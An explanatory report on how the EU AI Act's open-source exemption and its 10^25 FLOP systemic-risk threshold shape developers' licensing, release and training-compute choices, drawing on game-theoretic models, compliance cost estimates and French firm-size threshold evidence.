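# How the EU open-source exemption affects what AI developers train and release

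## What the exemption gives developers and where it stops

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission, in *AI Act*, calls it the first comprehensive legal framework for AI worldwide. Many of its rules cover finished products, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, but one chapter covers the models from which companies build such products. Under that chapter, developers who give a model away under an open licence have fewer documents to draw up. This exemption does not apply to models that pose what the Act terms systemic risk, which it presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

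Developers could keep their training below that threshold or loosen their licences to qualify. They could also keep a model closed if releasing it openly would bring no relief. How plausible these responses are depends on how much the relief is worth to different developers.

### Models, weights, licences and compute

A modern AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and its rivals, consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights, often many billions of them. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can then run or alter the model without asking the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. If a model is closed, its weights stay on the computers of the developer or a partner, and customers use the model through an app or a programming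 interface.

A model's licence determines what people may do with its published weights. A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, allows use, change and redistribution with almost no conditions. A restricted licence limits some users, uses, places or forms of resale, even though the weights are public. The AI Act treats models under these two kinds of licence quite differently, although people call both kinds of model "open source" in everyday speech.

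Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, that computers perform to train a model. It rises with the number of parameters and the amount of data. The European Commission acknowledges in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but prefers it because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets this part of the Act, and it will base its enforcement on them. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines date from 18 July 2025; one law firm gives the date as 18 July 2026, which appears to be a mistake.

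The exemption concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large body of data. A model trained only to transcribe speech or play chess does not count, even if its training took ten times as much compute. In practice, the exemption therefore matters for models trained with about 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. Smaller models normally have no general-purpose duties to be exempted from.

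The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name in the course of a commercial activity. They apply even if the provider charges nothing or is based outside the EU. Uploading weights to a public repository from which people in the EU can download them counts as placing the model on the market. People who adapt someone else's model usually do not become providers. On the Commission's reading, they do so only if they change the model significantly, and the indicative threshold is using a third as much compute for the change as went into the original.

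### What falls away and what stays

Every provider of a general-purpose model starts with four duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives in their current wording:

- technical documentation, covering how the provider trained and tested the model and how it scored, for the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for these models) and national authorities on request;
- information for companies that build the model into their own products, so that they understand its capabilities and limits;
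- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights-holders who have reserved their works;
- a public summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Article 54 adds a fifth obligation for providers outside the EU, who must appoint a representative established there before placing a model on the market.

The open-source exemption frees developers from having to prepare technical documentation, provide information to downstream companies and appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy, publish a training summary and cooperate with the authorities. Legislators gave two reasons for the exemption. Open models help research and growth, and developers who have published a model's weights and described the model have already provided much of the transparency that the paperwork is meant to ensure. The second reason does not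 apply to training data, so the copyright and training-summary duties remain. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, releasing a model openly does not necessarily reveal what went into it or how the developer dealt with copyright.

The exemption waives three duties, but it spares developers less work than that suggests. To qualify, a developer must publish information on the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into other systems. This overlaps heavily with what the developer would otherwise have to give downstream companies. Only providers outside the EU would have to appoint a representative, so waiving that duty does nothing for a French or German developer. The third waiver, from keeping a file on training and testing, helps every developer. A careful one would keep some of these records anyway, though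 perhaps not in the form the Act prescribes or up to date throughout the model's life. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, from Linux Foundation Europe, warns that the exemptions are "not blank cheques", which seems a fair description for general-purpose models.

### Who qualifies

A provider must meet conditions on the licence, on money and on publication, and must meet all of them.

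The licence has to let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If any of these rights is missing, the European Commission does not regard the licence as free and open-source, and the exemption does not apply. Disqualifying terms include restricting use to research or non-commercial purposes, banning redistribution, and requiring an extra licence once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. The licence may still set some conditions, for example that users credit the author or pass the model on under the same terms. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. Developers may verify users as long as this does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

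The Commission may consider a model monetised even if it is free to download. Developers monetise a model if they give it free to academics but charge businesses, or if they offer it solely through their own paid or advertising-funded website. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access also counts, unless the data serve only to keep the model secure. Selling optional support or premium versions with extra features does not count as monetisation if the open model remains fully usable without them. The exemption is therefore relevant to commercial laboratories as well as to universities and volunteers.

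The publication condition requires developers to publish the weights, information on the architecture and information on usage. It does not require them to publish training data or training code, so many qualifying models would not count as open source under the stricter definitions common among open-source advocates.

These conditions are all-or-nothing. A developer choosing a licence gets no relief by dropping only one of three restrictive clauses, but gets full relief once all three are gone.

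### The 10^25 line

The Act defines systemic risk in terms of "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are difficult to measure directly, the Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider shows otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can adjust the threshold as technology changes.

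A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Providers often learn this before they cross it, because developers allocate computing power well before a large training run and the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then, possibly months before the model is finished or the provider has decided whether to publish it. If the estimate is below, the provider must keep tracking the total for the rest of the model's life. The notification must give the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and explain the method.

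When submitting the notification, a provider may argue that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. It is also well advised to add details of the model's size, data and design. It cannot rely on safeguards to make its case, because the Commission's view is that a risk that needs mitigating still counts as a risk. Making the argument does not suspend any duties. If the Commission agrees, the systemic-risk duties end when it informs the provider, which must contact the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

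If an open developer's rebuttal succeeds, the model is no longer classed as having systemic risk, and it follows from the wording of Article 53 that the open-source exemption also applies again. For a model only a little above the threshold, a rebuttal should become more likely to succeed over time, because the Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold and compares the model with the most advanced ones at the moment of notification. As the most advanced models use more compute, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP will look less like one of them. But the provider cannot know whether a rebuttal will succeed when it plans the training run, so it still has to take the threshold into account.

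A provider whose model stays above the systemic-risk threshold must meet the duties in Article 55, even if the model has an open licence. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by other adequate means.

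### Dates and fines

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from then on. The Commission has been able to enforce them, including by fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any provider with turnover below €500 million, however small. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to mitigate risks or recall the model from the market. Exempt providers can also be fined over the copyright policy and the training summary.

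In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a simplification package, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". The package, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone any duties for general-purpose models. In the chapter on those models, it changed only one paragraph, on codes of practice, removing the Commission's option to give a code general validity through a formal act. The exemption, the 10^25 threshold, the systemic-risk duties and the maximum fines are unchanged.

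These dates limit what anyone can learn from developers' behaviour. Developers who released a model before August 2025 had no duties at the time, although they may have been preparing for them. For the following year they had duties but could not be fined. As of early October 2026, the power to fine is two months old, so most of the available record shows developers anticipating the law.

### Four cases, three choices

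In the table, "open" means a model meets every condition of the exemption, so an open-weight model under a restricted licence counts as closed. The table leaves out two exceptions: models below the systemic-risk threshold that the Commission designates as posing systemic risk anyway, and models above it whose providers successfully rebut that classification.

| Model | Technical documentation | Information for downstream companies | EU representative (non-EU providers) | Copyright policy and training summary | Notification and systemic-risk duties |
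|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, up to 10^25 FLOP | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Closed, up to 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open, above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closed, above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two lower rows are identical because the exemption gives developers no relief above the systemic-risk threshold. Losing that relief makes open release less attractive above the threshold than below it, but does not put it at a disadvantage to closed release. If something leads developers above the threshold to keep their weights closed, it has to be the systemic-risk duties or something outside the Act, such as the wish to sell access.

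Open and closed developers both bear the cost of the copyright policy and training summary, whatever the size of the model. Below the compute line, closed developers also bear the cost of the duties that the exemption waives for open ones. Any developer that crosses the line takes on the cost of notification and the systemic-risk duties. An open developer also loses the exemption, so it takes on the cost of the duties that had been waived. Only this last cost comes from the exemption. The cost of notification and the systemic-risk duties comes from the compute line and would remain if the EU repealed the exemption.

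This sum holds only if S is the same for open and closed models. The legal obligations are the same, but the work needed to meet them may differ. A provider must keep assessing and mitigating systemic risk for as long as the model is in use, and a developer who has published the weights cannot recall every copy or control how people alter them. If compliance is harder for open models, Article 55 makes the Act favour closed release above the systemic-risk threshold.

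Developers make three choices on which these rules could bear, and the rules bear on each differently.

The compute threshold gives every developer who sells into the EU some reason to train models with less than 10^25 FLOP. The exemption strengthens that reason only for developers who would release their models openly, and only by the amount D.

**Which licence to use.** The exemption acts alone on this choice, and only below the line. A developer who already publishes weights under a restricted licence can get D by removing every disqualifying term. Above the line, the Act's general-purpose duties are the same under any licence.

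**Whether to publish the weights.** Below the systemic-risk threshold, the exemption favours publication, again by D. Above it, the Act could favour one choice over the other only if the systemic-risk duties cost different amounts for open and closed models. The exemption applies to each model separately, so a developer can release its smaller models openly and keep its largest one closed without losing the exemption on the smaller ones. A company that gives away modest models to attract users and sells access to its best one would do the same without the AI Act.

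## What economic models predict about openness

Below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the exemption relieves open developers of three duties. Whether that persuades developers to open a model depends on what they would give up by doing so. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) is the formal work closest to the EU's rules. It uses game theory to study a regulator that rewards openness, and it cites the AI Act's exemption as a motivating case.

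### The players and their payoffs

In the game, a developer owns a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it to one field, as a legal-software company might do with a language model. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) had already analysed how such a pair bargains over revenue and how much effort each then invests. In that game, the developer chose only how good to make the model. Qiu and colleagues instead take the model's initial performance, α₀, as given and let the developer choose its openness, ω.

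Openness runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the developer releases nothing at all. Just above 0 it sells access and reveals almost nothing. At 1 it publishes every component, including training data, and puts no restrictions on use. The game then has four steps:

1. The regulator announces an openness standard, θ, and a cost, p. A model counts as open if ω is at least θ, and a developer whose model misses the standard pays p.
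2. The developer and the specialist agree on δ, the share of revenue that the developer would receive from a fully closed model.
3. The developer chooses ω or leaves the market.
4. The specialist improves the model's performance from α₀ to α₁, which brings in revenue equal to α₁.

The developer's payoff is

[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p,

where p applies only if ω is below θ. The first term is income. As openness rises, the developer loses sales revenue (δ) and gains indirect benefits such as reputation, worth ε per unit of performance. The second term, α₀ω, is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, including managing its risks, and it grows with both openness and performance. The third is the cost of running the model for customers, at c per unit of performance. This cost falls with openness because users of an open model run it themselves.

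The specialist's payoff is

[1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω.

The first term is the revenue left after the developer takes its share. The second is the cost of improving the model, which rises with the square of the improvement. This cost becomes prohibitive as ω approaches 0, because a model is hard to improve with almost no access to it. The third is the share of running costs that the specialist takes over.

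### The cost at which opening pays

The game is easiest to solve from the last step backwards. The specialist keeps improving the model until a little more improvement would cost as much as it earns, which gives

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2.

If the model is almost fully closed, the improvement shrinks to nothing and α₁ equals α₀. The developer then earns (δ − c)α₀ − p. If it opens the model exactly as far as the standard requires, it avoids p and earns [εθ + (δ − c)(1 − θ)]α₁ − α₀θ, with α₁ calculated at ω = θ. The two payoffs are equal when the cost is

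p* = (δ − c)α₀ − [εθ + (δ − c)(1 − θ)]α₁ + α₀θ.

Above p*, opening beats staying closed, as long as no other level of openness pays better than these two.

Proposition 3 in the July 2025 version of the paper gives a different formula: p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁. This is higher than p* by (δ − c)(α₁ − α₀). The proof uses the same α₁ for the open and the closed model, so it includes revenue for the closed developer from improvements that the paper's own solution for the specialist rules out. The formula therefore overstates how much regulation it takes to make a developer open its model. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, as *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025).

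The table below is an illustration calculated from the payoff functions with θ = 0.7, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.01. The revenue share is held fixed, although the players would renegotiate it in the full game. At these values, the developer has no better option than the two compared.

| | Weak model (α₀ = 0.1) | Strong model (α₀ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance after adaptation, if open | 0.395 | 1.295 |
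| Developer's payoff if closed, before paying p | 0.049 | 0.490 |
| Developer's payoff if open | 0.016 | −0.419 |
| Cost at which opening beats staying closed (p*) | 0.033 | 0.909 |
| Same cost according to Proposition 3 | 0.178 | 1.054 |
| What the developer does as p rises | Opens above 0.033 | Stays closed, then leaves above 0.49 |

The developer of the weak model opens it once p passes about 0.03. Under Proposition 3, it would stay closed at p = 0.1 and lose money, although opening would earn it a small profit. The developer of the strong model never opens. Its closed business stops being profitable at p = 0.49, so it leaves the market well before p reaches about 0.91, where opening would lose less than staying closed. With these values, developers open under pressure if their model's initial performance is below about 0.13 and leave if it is above.

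### Three possible results of regulation

Regulation can make both the developer and the specialist better off, as in an example from Qiu and colleagues with a weak model (α₀ = 0.1, ε = 0.1, c = 0.05). Without regulation, the developer keeps the model almost fully closed and takes 53% of the revenue, and each player earns 0.048. With a standard of 0.6 and a cost of 0.05, the developer opens the model to 0.6. Its payoff rises to 0.058 and the specialist's to 0.109, because the specialist can now improve the model a great deal.

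The penalty makes it reasonable for the specialist to give the developer a larger share. In the regulated case, the developer's share δ rises to 0.97, which compensates it for opening. Without the penalty, a developer with that share would earn 0.092 by staying closed, so the specialist would be unwise to agree to it. The penalty cuts the closed payoff to 0.042, below the 0.058 from opening, so the specialist can rely on the developer to open. If δ stayed at 0.53, the developer would still open under this rule, but it would earn only about 0.02, less than half of what it made before.

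With stronger models, regulation can at best move value from the developer to the specialist. In the paper's example with α₀ = 1, each starts with a payoff of about 0.49. Raising the standard makes the model more open and shifts payoff from the developer to the specialist, as long as the standard is low enough for the developer to comply. If the standard for the strong model in the table drops from 0.7 to 0.3, the developer now opens the model once p exceeds 0.38. The developer's payoff then falls from 0.49 to 0.11, the specialist's rises from 0.50 to 0.68, and performance improves by about 10%. Their combined payoff falls because releasing the model is costly. Qiu and colleagues compare this kind of transfer to Meta's Llama models, which earned Meta no licence fees but gave others a cheap basis for derivatives such as Vicuna and Alpaca.

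In the third result, regulation adds a cost without increasing openness. If the standard is too demanding relative to p, the cost of not meeting it, the developer keeps the model closed and pays p. The specialist bears part of that cost through a worse revenue share. If both the standard and p are very high, the developer withdraws the model and both players get nothing.

### Why strong models stay closed in the game

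Strong models are predicted to stay closed because a developer can sell them as they are and has less to gain from a specialist's improvement. That improvement adds 0.295 to performance in both columns of the table, which almost quadruples the weak model's performance but raises the strong model's by less than a third. Meanwhile, what the developer gives up by opening a model grows with the model's initial performance.

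The prediction also depends on a more doubtful assumption about the cost of open release. This cost, α₀ω, is 0.7 for the strong model, which exceeds the developer's total profit from staying closed. Qiu and colleagues justify it by the documentation and safety work that open release requires, but they do not estimate its size. Without this cost, the strong developer would release its model openly once p exceeded about 0.21. With the cost included, it would do so once p exceeded about 0.46 if the indirect benefits of openness were worth 0.6 per unit of performance instead of 0.1. The benefits may well be that large for a company that expects open release to bring in customers for its other products.

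The paper compares the prediction with actual releases. Pythia, a research model with no closed components, scored 893 on a public chatbot leaderboard, while Google's Gemini scored 1,380 with 92% of its components closed. But Llama 3, with downloadable weights, scored slightly higher than GPT-4. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the open-weight DeepSeek v3 of December 2024 almost equalled the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out six months earlier. These data suggest that stronger models tend to be more closed, but that open developers can catch up within months. They can't show the exemption's effect, because all of these models came out before the duties applied.

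Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, finds a similar tendency from a different starting point. In his model, a company that opens its technology speeds up the technology's growth but gives up immediate licensing profit. According to a summary in *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026), he also finds empirically that the incentive to open an AI model may weaken as its quality approaches the frontier, a result that does not depend on an exemption.

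### The openness trap

Qiu and colleagues model only one developer. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, add a rival and let the developer set its own price. They find that requiring full openness can reduce total welfare, defined as the profits of all the companies plus the benefit to users. They call this the openness trap.

The economic model has two periods. In the first, an established developer chooses how open to be and whether to charge a high or a low fee for using its AI model. A second company, the deployer, adapts the AI model for an application. In the second period, a rival AI model becomes available at the low fee, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

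Openness makes the established model cheaper to adapt now, but published tools and technical details also make the rival model cheaper to adapt later. Experience favors the established model, because a deployer that has used it heavily knows its quirks and would have to start again with the rival. Xu and colleagues show that the deployer stays if kQ₁ ≥ η₁, where k is the strength of this learning, Q₁ is the amount of adaptation in the first period and η₁ is the developer's openness in that period.

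The developer's best strategy depends on how strong learning is (k). If learning is weak, the developer opens the model fully, charges the high fee and lets the deployer leave. If learning is somewhat stronger, it still charges the high fee but restricts openness to keep the deployer. If learning is even stronger, it charges the low fee and opens the model more, though not fully, so that the deployer uses it heavily and gains experience.

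If a government requires full openness, the first strategy does not change, and welfare rises under the second. Under the third, the rival becomes so attractive that the developer can no longer keep the deployer, so the developer has no reason to charge the low fee. The higher fee can discourage adaptation more than openness encourages it. In the second period, the deployer benefits from a rival model that is easier to adapt. The trap arises when that benefit is too small to make up for the first-period loss.

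The trap covers only a narrow range of k in the paper's example, which sets the deployer's revenue at 5 per unit of use and the two fees at 2.5 and 0.5. With these values, k can range from 0 to about 0.267, and the formulas place the trap between about 0.257 and 0.267. At k = 0.26, the obligation cuts first-period adaptation from 5.4 to 3.1 and total welfare by about 3%. Below about 0.257, the obligation raises welfare or leaves it unchanged. The trap can also disappear if some of the deployer's experience carries over to the rival model.

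An earlier draft found a loss through a different mechanism. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, partial openness led early specialists to hold back their efforts to outcompete later ones. In both versions, more openness is not always better, but the mechanism seems to depend on how one models the market.

The trap is a fairly weak objection to the EU exemption. The AI Act does not oblige anyone to open a model, and a developer that would lose by it can stay closed and prepare the documents. The high fee is also hard to reconcile with a permissive licence, which lets anyone host the model. Competing cloud companies can then offer it for less, and the developer will struggle to raise its price. The trap is more relevant to proposals that would make disclosure compulsory for everyone. Even then, Xu and colleagues note that who receives the information matters, because documents that go confidentially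 to a regulator need not help rivals as published ones do.

### What other models add

Qiu and colleagues' game appears to be the only formal model built around an exemption for open AI models. Other work mostly explains why companies release models openly without an exemption, which helps in judging how much difference one could make.

Jamison and Yu fit an economic model to developers' documentation and data from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. In their account, companies open models anyway because they learn from outside developers' work how to improve the next generation, which then attracts more users. The estimate is preliminary, and the long-term benefit is partly an inference: Jamison and Yu assume that companies choose openness sensibly, so they attribute whatever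 short-term benefits can't explain to future ones. If the account is right, the paperwork saved under the exemption matters little compared with the value of a community of outside developers. Jamison and Yu also describe work by Leisten (2025), in which opening a model is profitable when the developer can earn enough from related services such as hosting.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) also extends the fine-tuning game, this time by adding safety. Its players invest in both performance and safety, and the regulator sets a minimum that each must reach. Its main warning is that weak safety rules can make matters worse. The paper does not model an exemption for open developers, so it does not show whether the EU's exemption would have that effect.

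### How well the game fits EU law

The game has no compute threshold, so every developer in it can avoid p by opening its model, however strong the model is. Under the AI Act, opening a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP brings no such relief. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimated that the EU threshold probably already covered several existing models. The game's prediction that the strongest models stay closed may still be correct for these models, but the exemption cannot be the cause. The game also cannot show whether developers train less to stay below the threshold, because it fixes the model's performance before the first move.

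Treating openness as one number causes a different problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes release as a spectrum, from fully closed models to ones with public weights, data and code and no restrictions on use. The EU test does not follow that spectrum. A fully published model with a non-commercial licence fails it, while one with secret training data can pass under Apache 2.0. The first is arguably more open, so no single value of θ can reproduce the law. One prediction still applies. Openness beyond the standard costs developers money and earns no further relief, so those who respond to the exemption should meet its conditions and go no further. In the EU, that would mean permissive licences and public weights, but no more disclosure of training data than the Act already requires.

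The game also omits other companies and public safety. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that developers may meet a standard because they expect competitors to do so, even when the cost of missing it is trivial. That would make the exemption more effective than the game predicts. The researchers also assume that more openness and better performance are generally good, so an outcome that benefits both players may not benefit society if the AI model is dangerous.

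The largest uncertainty is the size of p. In the EU, p is what the exemption saves a developer after the cost of qualifying, and it varies between developers. Even the weak developer in the table opens only when p exceeds about two-thirds of what it would earn by staying closed. A few documents and a representative are unlikely to cost a large company that much. The saving could matter to a small developer with little revenue, or to one for which open and closed release are almost equally profitable.

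## What crossing the compute line costs

A simpler model than Qiu and colleagues' game can include the compute threshold as a step in cost. A developer whose training passes 10^25 FLOP takes on a set of duties all at once, however small the overshoot. Published estimates are rough, but they give an idea of how large the step is and how much of it comes from the exemption.

### The step and its two parts

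Let V(c) be what a model trained with compute c is worth to its developer, minus the cost of training. That value can include reputation as well as revenue. Without regulation, the developer would choose the c at which V is highest. The line makes no difference to a developer whose preferred c is 10^25 or less. A developer who would prefer more has to decide whether the extra value justifies the extra duties.

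Let K be the cost of notifying the Commission and meeting the systemic-risk duties (S above), and E the value of the exemption that an open developer loses by crossing the line (D above). Then:

- a closed developer stops at the line if V(c) − V(10^25) is less than K;
- an open developer stops at the line if V(c) − V(10^25) is less than K + E.

The exemption changes an open developer's decision only when the gain from crossing the line is between K and K + E. If the gain is less than K, the developer would stay below the line even if the EU repealed the exemption. If it is more than K + E, the developer crosses anyway. Simply counting open models just under 10^25 FLOP therefore overstates the exemption's effect, because the count includes developers who would stay below the line because of K alone.

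A fair test compares bunching among open and closed developers. K causes bunching in both groups, so only the additional bunching among open developers can come from E. This comparison can still mislead, because open developers may have smaller budgets, and K may be higher for them if published weights make risks harder to manage. Open-weight models under restricted licences are a better comparison group. Their weights are also public, so K should be similar, but they never qualified for the exemption, so they have no E to lose.

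The difference may be hard to see. As an illustration, if V falls with the square of the distance from the developer's preferred compute, measured in orders of magnitude, then the range of preferred compute levels from which developers drop back to the line grows with the square root of the cost of crossing it. With K at €620,000 and E at €100,000, the values used below, that range would be only about 8% wider for open developers than for closed ones.

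### Estimates of K and E

The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo that a non-profit wrote for the final negotiations on the Act. It covers a draft by the European Parliament, Article 28b, which was stricter on ordinary models than the final law and applied to open-source models as well. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the memo's assumptions give these costs:

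- about €480,000 for internal evaluations, which occupy five additional staff on San Francisco salaries for four months;
- about €138,000 for external evaluation, with an even chance that the model fails and needs a second round;
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system.

The total is about €980,000. Only the evaluations resemble the systemic-risk duties in the final Act, and they come to about €620,000.

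This is probably too low for K as a whole. The memo leaves out incident reporting and the cost of protecting the weights against theft, and it assumes evaluation takes a few months rather than continuing throughout a model's life. The Future Society also used the result to argue for stricter rules, so it had some interest in a low figure. On the other hand, it assumed salaries that are, by its own account, two or three times European levels.

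The Code of Practice contains no cost estimate. It says only that systemic-risk work "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Under the Code, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. To meet such deadlines, a company needs people on call even in a year without incidents.

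Large developers already do some of this work, and K includes only what the Act adds. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* matches each safety measure in the Code's third draft with relevant passages from the safety frameworks and model documentation of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage judged that draft's heaviest requirements mostly feasible for big companies. A start-up without a safety team would have to pay for most of K from scratch.

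E is harder to estimate. About €330,000 of the memo's €360,000 for paperwork is for the quality management system, which is not among the duties the exemption waives. The remaining €20,000 to €30,000 is the Commission's 2021 figure for documenting one high-risk AI system. Counting the higher figure twice, once for the authorities' file and once for the information to downstream companies, gives €60,000. Adding a guess of €40,000 for a representative in the EU brings E to €100,000. This is probably too high, because an exempt developer must publish much of the same information anyway.

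Some cost estimates are larger, but they are for finished AI systems. The same newsletter article cites an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of roughly $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year for a high-risk system. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some types of system, or up to 17% of a system's total expense. A company that sells recruitment software may face such costs, but these estimates are a poor guide to what a model provider would spend on the two sets of documents it has to prepare.

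### A start-up and a large company

The value of K and E to a developer depends on how much it spends on training. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at tens of millions of euros. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an estimate of $41 million for training GPT-4, which used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP according to The Future Society. That is about $20 million, or €18 million, per 10^25 FLOP. Newer chips have probably lowered the cost since.

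The Future Society puts the investment in a model at the line at €234 million because it includes a year's wages and the full purchase price of the chips. Its headline result, that the €980,000 cost of compliance is 0.42% of the investment, depends on including them. The same €980,000 is more than 5% of the cost of an €18 million training run. The lower percentage is more appropriate for a company that buys a cluster for a single model, and the higher one for a company that rents computing time or uses its chips for many models.

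The table applies these figures to a start-up that wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and a large company that wants to use 10^26. Since V is net of training cost, V(c) − V(10^25) is the profit from the computing beyond the line, which the table shows as a return on the cost of that computing. The table is an illustration, and K includes only the memo's evaluation costs.

| | Start-up, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Large company, 10^26 FLOP |
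|---|---|---|
| Cost of computing beyond the line | €3.6 million | €162 million |
| K | €0.62 million | €1.05 million |
| E | €0.1 million | €0.1 million |
| If closed, stops at the line when the return is below | 17% | 0.65% |
| If open, stops at the line when the return is below | 20% | 0.71% |

If the start-up expects the extra €3.6 million to return 10%, it will stay at 10^25 FLOP whether its model is open or closed. The exemption changes its decision only if it expects a return between 17% and 20%. The large company will cross the line unless it expects almost no return from the additional computing, and the exemption makes practically no difference to its decision.

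How far a developer plans to go past the line matters more than the size of the company. If the start-up planned to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it would spend €36 million beyond the line, and a return of about 2% on that spending would be enough for an open developer to cross. The rules should therefore mostly affect developers who would otherwise go slightly over the line.

A higher K would give companies more reason to stay below the line, but it would make the exemption relatively less important. If security, monitoring and legal advice raised K to €5 million for both companies, the start-up would stay below the line unless the extra computing more than doubled its money. Losing the exemption would raise the required return only from 139% to 142%. The large company would still cross for a return of a little over 3%.

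K may also fall after a developer's first model crosses the line. Each model needs its own risk assessment, but the European Commission accepts that providers can develop some mitigations once and apply them to all their relevant models. A developer that has already built a safety team and reporting procedures for one model has less reason to keep the next one below the line.

### French firms with 49 employees

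French labour law offers evidence that businesses respond to thresholds of this kind. A firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, establish a profit-sharing plan and report its labour contracts in detail every month. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of such duties using tax records covering about 2.2 million firms a year from 1995 to 2007.

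In this model, a manager of ability α who employs n people produces αf(n) and pays each a wage w. Staying at 49 employees yields a profit of αf(49) − 49w. Growing beyond that yields αf(n) − τwn − F, where τ raises the cost of every worker and F is a fixed cost. The manager stays at 49 if the first profit is larger. This is the same comparison as V(c) − V(10^25) against K. The least able managers would never reach 50 employees, the most able grow past that size anyway, and those in between stop at 49.

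In one year's data, 416 manufacturing firms had 49 employees and only 160 had 50. The excess of firms just below 50 employees begins at about 46, and the Banque de France (2017) describes a shortage of firms with 50 to 60. Beyond this gap, the number of firms falls with size at the usual rate but from a lower level. Garicano and colleagues infer from this downward shift that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. A purely fixed cost would create the excess and the gap without the shift.

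Gourio and Roys (2014) read the French evidence differently in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*. They model the rules as a one-off cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees, plus a continuing payroll tax. They estimate the one-off cost to be about a year's average salary and the continuing tax to be small. The AI Act's costs look more like this, because a developer pays most when it first sets up its procedures.

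Some French firms that appeared to stay small may have under-reported their size. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022) shows that the peak at 49 employees appears in the sizes that employers declare to the tax authorities, but not in those that researchers reconstruct from individual social-security records. It concludes that a large proportion of employers manipulate the number, and suggests that the rules may cost less than studies assuming perfect compliance had found. AI developers also report their own training compute, so a cluster of reported figures just below 10^25 FLOP could mean that developers used less compute, or only that they reported less. Misreporting is riskier for an open-weight model, because outsiders can often estimate its compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

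The comparison with French firms is also weak because the French cost rises with every worker, so it makes large firms smaller too. K grows much more slowly than compute. The Future Society estimates that evaluations cost 70% more for a model with ten times the compute. The AI Act should therefore produce an excess of models below the line and a gap just above it, but have little effect on much larger models.

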